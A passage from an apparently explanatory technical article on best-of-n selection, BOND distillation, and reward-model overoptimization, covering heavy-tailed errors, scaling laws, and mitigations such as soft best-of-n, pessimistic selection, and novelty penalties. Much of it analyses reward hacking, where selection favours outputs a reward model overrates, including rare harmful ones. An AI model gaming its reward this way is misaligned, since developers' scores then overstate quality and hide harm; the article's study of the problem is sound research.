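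The limit is relative to the model that generated the examples. In *Marathoner*, Kimi K3 generated the examples and the developers trained Qwen3.5-9B on them. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, the developers sampled from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the accepted outputs, and then began another stage of reinforcement learning. A low harm rate in the pretrained model would therefore not limit the trained model's harm rate, even if the trained model imitated the accepted outputs exactly.

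Best-of-n distillation trains a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n would select from many. BOND, a version developed at Google DeepMind by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), repeatedly imitates best-of-2. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of BOND among the methods used in the reinforcement learning stage of Gemma 3, which the company has released.

Each round of BOND starts from an anchor, a copy of the model that is updated during training. The method draws two outputs from the anchor and trains the model to imitate the better one. It also draws an output from the model itself and penalizes that output if it scores below both anchor outputs. A further penalty discourages the model from giving outputs much higher probability than the anchor does.

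### Why k rounds equal best-of-nᵏ

If a single draw from the original base distribution scores at or below some value with probability F, the best of n draws does so with probability Fⁿ. If a model learns this best-of-n distribution exactly, a single draw from that model also has probability Fⁿ, and applying best-of-n to it gives (Fⁿ)ⁿ. After k rounds, the probability is F raised to the power nᵏ, the same as for best-of-nᵏ on the original base.

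A knockout tournament gives the same result. If eight groups of eight each produce a winner, the best of those winners is the best of all 64, and a third round makes it the best of 512. Three rounds of best-of-8 can therefore raise a harm rate of one in a million to about 0.05%. If the factors of eight added instead of multiplying, the rate would be 0.0024%.

The equality between k exact rounds of best-of-n and a single best-of-nᵏ requires a fixed reward model and tie-breaking rule. If the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, the rankings change and the equality fails. The cap of nᵏ on density ratios still holds, because each exact round can raise an output's probability at most n-fold under any ranking. Using best-of-n again after deployment raises the cap to nᵏ⁺¹.

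With n = 2, ten rounds amount to best-of-1,024 and twenty to best-of-1,048,576, even though each choice is between only two outputs. Sessa and colleagues value the saved computation but warn that too large an effective n eventually overoptimizes the reward.

During BOND training of Gemma 7B, the KL divergence from the original model rose steadily and roughly linearly. The formula for best-of-nᵏ predicts this, since each exact round of best-of-2 eventually adds about 0.69 nats. Each round also doubles the worst-case factor. At 10 nats, the equivalent n is about 60,000. The developer doesn't have to choose this n in advance, so the decision about when to stop training also determines how much protection the original harm rate still provides.

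### When the imitation is imperfect

Because a real model learns from a finite set of examples and generalizes to everything else, it can give probability to an output that the base model could never produce. That output's density ratio is infinite, so imperfect imitation removes the cap for any values of n and k.

A small imitation error can raise the harm rate more than the selection itself does. Suppose the base harm rate is one in a million and a developer trains a model on best-of-8 outputs. With exact imitation, the trained model's harm rate would be at most eight in a million. If the model instead gives 0.1% of its probability to new harmful outputs, its harm rate is 125 times that limit.

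As with the imitation of a trusted agent, this error would be hard to detect in ordinary fine-tuning because it adds only 0.001 nats to the KL divergence that training minimizes. If a developer knew that no event's probability differed from the target by more than δ, the limit would be np + δ. But checking that δ is at most one in a million is no easier than measuring the trained model's harm rate directly.

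BOND's penalties on the model's own outputs should help, because they apply to text that best-of-n would rarely or never produce. But they cover only what the model writes during training, and a harmful output with a probability of one in a million may never come up.

Gui and colleagues trained a small model on best-of-8 outputs, but it imitated best-of-8 sampling imperfectly. Fine-tuning on the best outputs alone improved the model only slightly. They also tried training on pairs of the best and worst outputs, with a target for how much the probability of the best should rise relative to that of the worst. The target was correct for best-of-8, but the model could also approach it by making both outputs less likely, as long as the worst output's probability fell further.

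In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long replies. That is a mild fault, but the pairs of examples hadn't determined where the probability would go, and it might have gone to something worse. BoNBoN combines the two objectives so that the winners must stay likely, and it came much closer to true best-of-n than either objective alone.

An error from one round also becomes part of the base distribution for the next. If the reward model ranks the new harmful outputs first, two more rounds of best-of-8 raise their probability from 0.1% to 6.2%, even if the imitation is exact in both rounds. A developer who had measured only the original model would have expected a harm rate of at most 0.05% after all three rounds.

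## How best-of-n finds the errors of a reward model

Limits such as np hold even for the worst possible reward model. Real reward models usually rank two ordinary outputs correctly, so selection usually improves answers at first. As n grows, though, the selected output increasingly comes from the few with the highest scores. An output can score that high because it is excellent or because the reward model greatly overrates it.

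### The winner's curse

Even if a reward model's errors average zero over all outputs, the error on the output that best-of-n selects is positive on average, because overrated outputs are more likely to be selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) relates this to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders each estimate an item's value, the winner is often the one who overestimated it most, and so tends to overpay.

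Suppose true reward and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is their sum, which has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 gains 2.51 × √2 = 3.55 in proxy reward. Because true reward and error vary equally, each accounts for half of this gain on average, so true reward rises by only 1.77.

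*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions: the share of the proxy gain that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the error. If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, best-of-100 would gain 5.61 in proxy reward but only 1.12 in true reward. The noisier reward model would seem to work better if it were judged by its own scores.

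In this model, a higher score always means a higher true reward on average, so average true reward keeps rising with n, at half the rate of the proxy. The winner's curse alone can therefore explain why true reward rises less than the proxy, but not why it would fall.

### Why the tail of the error decides the outcome

Now add a rare fault to the same example. One output in 1,000 gets a proxy reward of 10, whatever its quality.

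| n | Proxy reward, no fault | True reward, no fault | Chance that the winner is faulty | True reward with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | above 99.9% | 0.00 |

With 10,000 draws, the selected output is almost always one affected by the fault. The fault affects good and bad outputs alike, so selecting for it amounts to choosing at random, and the average true reward returns to that of a single draw. Yet the fault raises the reward model's average squared error only from 1 to 1.1, which few developers would notice.

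The same thing happens without any distinct fault if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function. If true reward and error are both normal, an output with a proxy reward of 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to have a true reward of 5 and an error of 5 as a true reward of 0 and an error of 10. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the split of 0 and 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality.

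*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The proof assumes that error and true reward are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than above), and that the true reward has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the accepted outputs approaches that of the base distribution. Accepting outputs above a threshold is quantilizing, and best-of-n works like a quantilizer with a random q that shrinks as n grows, so best-of-n loses its gains in the same way.

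The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that selection loses all its benefit, though under these assumptions the average doesn't fall below that of a single draw.

Kwa and colleagues also prove the opposite for light tails. If true reward has no upper limit, and the error is independent of true reward and has a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

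Simulations of best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws tested both results. The true reward had a standard deviation of 2 and the error usually had one of 1, so most of the variation in scores reflected real quality. With normal errors, true reward kept rising as the number of draws grew. In all six combinations with heavy-tailed errors based on Student's t or lognormal distributions, it rose and then fell, and in five of them the decline began at around 100 to 1,000 draws. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, selection never helped much.

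A KL penalty also fails when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the base probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that scores above 1,000 with probability 1% adds about 10 or more to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the base model. A policy that scores above a million with probability one in 100,000 adds as much with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Since such a policy hardly differs from the base model, its true reward may hardly improve. Best-of-n can't produce such a policy with a modest n, because it makes an output at most n times as likely, while the first policy above makes the high-scoring outputs ten million times as likely.

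### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

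Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used a method designed for finding jailbreaks to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The sequences they found had only modest scores and were extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

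This evidence is reassuring but limited. A sample of 16,000 texts is too small to reliably reveal a fault that occurs once in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The researchers also found that the scores have light tails and inferred that the errors probably do too. Most importantly, light tails guarantee improvement only if errors are independent of quality.

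### A gold reward model as a substitute for people

Testing whether true reward declines in practice requires a true reward for thousands of outputs, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, selected outputs with each proxy, and recorded the gold scores of the selected outputs.

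For best-of-n, the gain in gold score fitted the curve

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence given by the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further selection counteracts the rise. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and disappears at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. That the formula is only an upper bound doesn't affect the fit, since it serves here just to convert n into a position on the horizontal axis.

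Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws, and the curve predicted the results well. This is better evidence for the curve than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies gave better gold scores and smaller values of β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When a model five times as large wrote the outputs, selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

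"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall in the early gain to ordinary noise, as in the Gaussian example, and the later decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep favoring length well past the point where it helps.

The gold model is itself a reward model, so it can share mistakes with the proxy. When it does, the experiment counts outputs that exploit those mistakes as real improvements. The design also leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

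### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues found light tails, which seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because light tails should rule out such a decline if errors are independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that errors depend on true reward, because outputs selected for a large error tend to have features people dislike. They also allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

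Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that dependence can harm best-of-n even when errors are normally distributed. If errors vary more for some outputs than for others, the highest scores eventually come from the outputs with the most variable errors as n grows. If those outputs are bad, best-of-n then does worse than a random draw.

Suppose that 99% of outputs are good, and a reward model gives them an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are bad, and their average score is −1 with a standard deviation of 3. Bad outputs score lower on average, but about one output in 3,900 scores above 5, and 88% of those are bad. Best-of-n with a large enough n will therefore usually select a bad output. In one of Gui, Shao and colleagues' simulations, true reward declined in this way even though the reward model ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

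### What later measurements confirmed and changed

Several other studies have found a similar decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fits their results with the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, found that best-of-n could get worse on standard benchmarks as computation increased, and that the decline began earlier with general reward models than with one trained for the task. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that performance rises and then falls.

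Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score rose linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in log M was about as good. Either way, the score rises slowly with more data, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only 40%.

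Their theory also indicates that the KL budget, which limits how strongly a developer can select, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theory assumes that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, so it is better suited to predicting average gains than rare failures.

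Output quality doesn't always decline under best-of-n. Gui, Shao and colleagues used public data to test 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of outputs was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code. One of those reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. With three others, including one of 340 billion parameters, any selection made the programs worse, by 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. These results show where current reward models are weak with a few dozen draws, but the tests didn't cover thousands of draws.

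### How often the curve can turn

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the average true reward of its outputs depends on the average true reward at each percentile of the proxy ranking. A developer can calculate the overall average by weighting percentile u by nuⁿ⁻¹. At n = 64, half of this weight falls on roughly the top 1% of the ranking.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. They distinguish four shapes for this curve, depending on whether true reward rises or falls with proxy percentile at each end of the ranking.

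| Shape | Bottom of the ranking | Top of the ranking | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Keeps falling |

In one illustration of reward hacking, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a response's percentile under the reward model. True reward peaks near the 92nd percentile. With that peak scaled to 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.32 for best-of-80 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000.

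The theorem is too general because it covers every bounded true reward. Its proof takes a result about a fixed function and applies it to a function that changes with n. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a sound version, in which the curve of expected true reward against n has no more turning points than true reward has across the proxy percentiles. So if true reward has a single peak across the percentiles, the curve changes direction at most once as n grows.

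The average true reward can change direction more times as n grows if quality has a more complicated relationship with the reward model's score. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses scoring between the 90th and 99th percentiles or between the 99.99th and 99.999th, and 0 for all others. The average is 0.09 for a single draw, 0.71 for best-of-25, 0.09 for best-of-1,000 and 0.70 for best-of-25,000, after which it falls again. A developer who tested up to 1,000 draws would see an ordinary case of reward hacking and miss the second peak.

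### Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

If the top-scoring output is often a mistake, one remedy is soft best-of-n, which relies on it less. The method draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the output's proxy reward. At λ = 0 every output is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

In the example of four replies about a blocked drain, soft best-of-4 with λ = 1 returns the two harmful replies with probabilities of 40% and 30%, for a total of 70%. Ordinary best-of-4 always returns a harmful reply, and a random choice would do so half the time. Softening reduces the damage from a bad ranking, but it can't do better than chance when the reward model ranks harmful outputs first.

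Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The average number of draws is therefore μ + 1, and because μ needn't be a whole number, a developer can adjust the strength of selection continuously. The method closely approximates the policy that weights outputs exponentially by their proxy percentile. At the same average percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that policy's. It can multiply an output's probability by at most μ + 1, the same limit as for best-of-n with n = μ + 1.

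Each method has a setting to choose, either n, λ or μ. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing it, works in three steps:

1. Collect outputs with both a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile.
3. Find the setting at which a slight increase would no longer change the average true reward.

In the example above, this gives n = 12. The labels for true reward might come from a stronger reward model or a language model judge, which would take too much compute to run on every request but is practical for a single calibration.

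HedgeTune depends on the curve having one turning point. If there are several, it may find the wrong one, and if the curve falls before it rises, the turning point is the worst setting. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, and they acknowledge that soft best-of-n is harder to tune.

The number of labels also limits how far anyone can trust the result. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking can change the average by at most nδ times the range of true reward. A defect in the top 0.01% therefore has little effect until n approaches 10,000. A set of 1,000 labeled outputs will usually contain no example of it.

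### Khalaf and colleagues' experiments

In the first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built an error into the proxy reward. They had a model with 1.4 billion parameters write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and used a reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy matched the true reward except among the best 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, where it fell as the true reward rose. They measured how often the selected summary's true reward was at least 10% higher than that of a random summary.

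This measure rose and then fell with best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. Even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ performed 10% better than best-of-n from about 50 draws onward. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but it doesn't measure how common such errors are, because the error was deliberately placed at the top of the ranking.

The second experiment used proxy reward models with learned errors. The researchers trained these proxies, each with 44 million parameters, on preferences from a gold model called AlpacaRM. They used 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each of the eight combinations with four random seeds. They then scored 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts.

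Reward hacking was worse with wrong labels and with less training data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost level instead of collapsing. In some runs, true reward fell from the start, so a single draw from the base model was best. In others, true reward fell or stayed level over small and medium n and then rose. These proxies were tiny by current standards, so the variety of curve shapes is more informative than the exact values of n where the curves turned.

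### Rare harm beneath a rising average

All these curves show average quality, which can hide rare harmful outputs. Suppose that, in the Gaussian example without the fault, one output in a million is harmful and has a true reward of −5, but the reward model scores it above everything else.

| n | Average true reward | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1 in 100,000 |
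| 100 | 1.77 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.65 | 1 in 100 |

The average rises at every step while the harm rate grows almost 10,000-fold. The average peaks at about 20,000 draws, when nearly 2% of the selected outputs are harmful, so a developer who chose n to maximize the average would pick one of the most dangerous values on the curve.

Only an enormous penalty for harm would move the peak. At n = 100, the harmful output would need a true reward of about −18,000 to cancel the average gain. Training on comparisons does little to push a reward model toward such a number. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of five points already predicts that more than 99% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring output, so larger gaps barely improve the fit.

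Harm this rare would also be easy to miss in the data. Aouad and colleagues evaluated 8,192 outputs for each of 128 prompts, about a million in all, so their data would contain roughly one such output. The evaluation would detect it only if the gold model scored it as harmful.

An average can hide harmful outcomes unless they are also counted separately. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots and records both how often the robot completes its task safely and how often it violates a constraint. With 75 candidates, soft best-of-n helped modestly, but no single setting was best on both measures for every type of error.

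## Selection rules that limit the damage from reward errors

The best n for a prompt depends on where the reward model is wrong, which a developer rarely knows. Khalaf and colleagues studied soft best-of-n and HedgeTune, which can reduce the decline in true reward, but only with a well-chosen setting. Other researchers have looked for selection rules that lose little true reward wherever the errors are.

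### Ensembles and closeness penalties

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests two best-of-n selection rules that score each output with several reward models. One rule uses the lowest score, and the other uses the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In the experiments, true reward did not decline at large n under either rule, but it did under a plain average when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

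An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, and training several reward models is expensive. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) keeps one reward model but favors outputs close to what the base model usually writes. A simple KL penalty didn't improve on best-of-n in most cases. The paper instead proposes rewarding an output for resembling the other candidates, so a strange output with a high score loses points. This requires comparing every pair of candidates, which is about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 candidates.

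Best-of-n can need such a correction even with few draws. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 draws when a quarter of the labels were wrong, which is about how often human raters disagree.

### Coverage and the loss from best-of-n

Huang and colleagues worked out how much true reward a selection rule must lose when its reward model is imperfect. They measure this loss, called regret, as the average true reward of a comparator minus that of the selected outputs. The comparator is any better policy that a developer might hope to match.

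How hard the comparator is to match depends on coverage. If g(y) is the comparator's probability of output y and b(y) is the base probability, the coverage coefficient is

C = Σ g(y) × g(y)/b(y)

C is the comparator's density ratio relative to the base model, averaged over the comparator's own outputs. It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the two, and a low C means the base model covers the comparator's outputs well. Suppose 5% of the base model's draws answer a question correctly, and the comparator returns only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely under the comparator as under the base model, so C is 20.

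The other quantity is the reward model's mean squared error under the base distribution, written ε². For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor and once n is large enough,

regret ≤ R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²)

where R is the range of the true reward. The part with n in the denominator is the loss from drawing too few outputs to find a good one. It shrinks as n grows. The part with the square root is the loss from reward errors, and it grows.

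The square root comes from the limit on density ratios. The average error after selection equals the average, over the base model's outputs, of each output's density ratio times its error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average squared density ratio. In best-of-n, density ratios average 1 and never exceed n, so their average square is at most n and the average error is at most ε√n.

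With ε = 0.01, reward errors can cause a loss of 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000. If true reward runs from 0 to 1, a loss of 1 is the whole range. The table adds the loss from too few draws for C = 20, ignoring constants.

| n | Loss from too few draws | Loss from reward errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 700 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

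Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any n above a small constant, there is a case with good coverage and an error of at most ε in which best-of-n loses on the order of √(nε²), up to logarithmic factors. The most damaging errors fall on outputs with a base probability of about 1/n, which are rare enough to hardly affect ε² but common enough to turn up among n draws. With ε = 0.01, for example, the reward model could overrate 1% of outputs by 0.1 at n = 100, or 0.01% of outputs by 1 at n = 10,000.

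Tuning n can't fully solve the problem. Even with the best n, the worst-case regret of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error a thousandfold cuts this regret only a hundredfold. The lower bound for all selection rules is smaller. When C is at least 16, every rule loses at least ¼ × ε√C in some case, which is about 0.011 in the example.

Best-of-n comes much closer to that limit if the comparator doesn't raise any output's probability too far. When every density ratio is at most 20, about 92 draws are enough to reduce the total in the example to about 0.11. But a comparator with a low average ratio can still raise the probability of a few outputs enormously, which makes the better guarantee of little use.

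### A pessimistic rule

In best-of-n, one number determines both how widely the developer searches and how strongly selection relies on the reward model. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these by adding a setting β. A higher β means less reliance on the scores. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw n outputs, score them, and find a threshold λ. The amounts by which scores exceed λ, with lower scores counted as zero, must average β.
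2. Give each output a weight equal to its excess over λ divided by β. The weights average 1, so each one is the density ratio the algorithm aims for.
3. Go through a set of n draws in order, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could earn. Return the first accepted output.

An output halfway between the threshold and the maximum possible score therefore has a 50% chance of acceptance when its turn comes.

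The earlier prompt with three outputs shows the effect of β. The dull, good and harmful outputs had proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and true rewards of 1, 5 and −5.

| β | Threshold λ | Dull | Good | Harmful | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 78.3% | 18.8% | 2.9% | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 35.6% | 54.0% | 10.4% | 2.54 |
| 0.12 | 1.00 | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 3.33 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 0% | 72.7% | 27.3% | 2.27 |
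| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −5.00 |

These figures don't depend on n. With more draws, the algorithm estimates λ more accurately and is less likely to reject every draw and fall back on an untested one, but its target distribution stays the same. In best-of-n, the target distribution becomes more extreme as n increases.

The fixed target also bounds the density ratios. Because λ is never more than β below the average score, no weight can exceed R/β + 1, where R now also covers the range of the scores. The weights grow linearly with the score, so a high score counts for much less than under exponential weighting. The resulting policy maximizes average proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to its chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because the penalty limits the influence of high scores on outputs where the reward model is unlikely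 to be accurate.

Up to constants, and for any n that is large enough, they prove that

regret ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/β

Here the βC term accounts for regret from being too cautious, and ε²/β for regret from trusting wrong scores. Setting β = ε/√C makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then on the order of ε√C, the best any algorithm can guarantee. In the running example with C = 20 and ε = 0.01, this β is about 0.0022 and each of the three terms is about 0.045. The algorithm needs on the order of R/β draws, or about 450, times a logarithmic factor. Any algorithm that matches the guarantee needs at least on the order of 1/ε draws, or 100 here.

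The guarantee is a lower bound on performance. If the algorithm does better than this bound at a small n, its results can still get worse as n grows, but they can't fall below the bound. A developer would need to know C and ε to calculate the ideal β, and in practice has to tune β instead.

### Tests with four reward models

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on grade-school maths (the GSM8K benchmark), harder competition maths, and college questions in maths and chemistry. They used small open base models, including Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192. The four reward models ranged from 1.4 billion parameters (OASST) to about 7 billion (Armo).

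The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on grade-school maths relative to a single draw.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| Armo | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

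The pessimistic rule prevented the damage from the weakest reward model. With the strongest reward model, it made no clear difference for Phi-3-Mini and lost a substantial gain for Mistral-7B. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but fixed n at 8,192. They found that best-of-n with a well-tuned n performed about as well as the pessimistic rule.

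Their explanation is that answers in these tasks are either right or wrong. The ideal comparator therefore raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so its largest density ratio is no higher than its average. Their theory already predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in this case. They expect a larger difference when graders also check the reasoning, but they didn't test that. A preliminary trial on open-ended requests was too noisy to show which rule performed better.

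Pessimism can also be unnecessary. On one maths question, the Armo reward model's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so best-of-n would always get that question right with enough draws.

### Is average reward the right measure?

Sriraman and Block object to the use of squared error in these results. Multiplying every score by ten leaves best-of-n's choices unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists. They instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two base draws differently, and they judge selection by its win rate.

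By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the pessimistic rule can be arbitrarily worse than a newly proposed variant. Best-of-n still causes reward hacking when n is too large. The new variant penalizes a policy for any probability it gives an output above M times that output's base probability, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

This argument works well for chat, where developers compare outputs in pairs. It is less helpful for safety, because rare harms barely change win rates. Sriraman and Block also show that a low rate of disagreement does not ensure a small loss in average true reward.

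Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, accept average reward as the measure but object to using the same degree of pessimism on every prompt. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and estimate how densely the scores cluster near the top. The rule behaves more like soft best-of-n when high scores are rare, and more like the pessimistic rule when many outputs score near the maximum. It did better than fixed rules in a range of maths, multiple-choice and preference tests. However, the estimate uses only proxy rewards, so it can't show whether the high-scoring outputs are excellent or overrated.

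### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

The pessimistic rule holds back every output that selection would make much more likely, including those that the reward model scores correctly. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes lowering the score only for outputs that look unfamiliar to the reward model.

In this method, the developer trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary outputs from the base model. The network's prediction error is much larger on text unlike its training data. The developer subtracts a multiple of this error from each output's reward score and returns the output with the highest result. The method requires a set of prompts and access to the reward model's internals, but no new labels.

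The researchers tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on grade-school maths. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | With penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Competition maths | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
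| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on grade-school maths. On the two harder tasks, however, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar output would have worked better. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty favored short answers in the requested format, which may explain part of its success on tasks of this kind.

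In a comparison on grade-school maths, the best final accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor was trained on the reward model's activations and 74.9% when it was trained on the output of a randomly initialized network. A larger predictor fitted the activations more closely but did slightly worse, apparently because it also predicted unusual text too well.

The supporting theorem assumes a much simpler setting, in which outputs are normally distributed points in space, both rewards are linear, and the reward model is exactly right except in directions that don't affect true reward. Under further conditions on the predictor, the method's advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(log n). The paper presents this setting as an illustration, not as a realistic model of language. The theorem gives no guarantee for an output that is harmful but familiar, since such an output has a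 small prediction error and keeps its score.

### Adding noise to protect raters

A reward model's choices can reveal information about the people whose preferences trained it. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) shows that random noise used to protect those people can also reduce reward hacking. The method uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what the system returns. With a privacy budget of P, changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^P.

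A simpler method adds noise to each score and returns the output with the highest noisy score. With a suitable noise distribution, this is exactly soft best-of-n. The developer must know Δ, the most that one person's data can change any score, and sets the noise scale to 2Δ/P.

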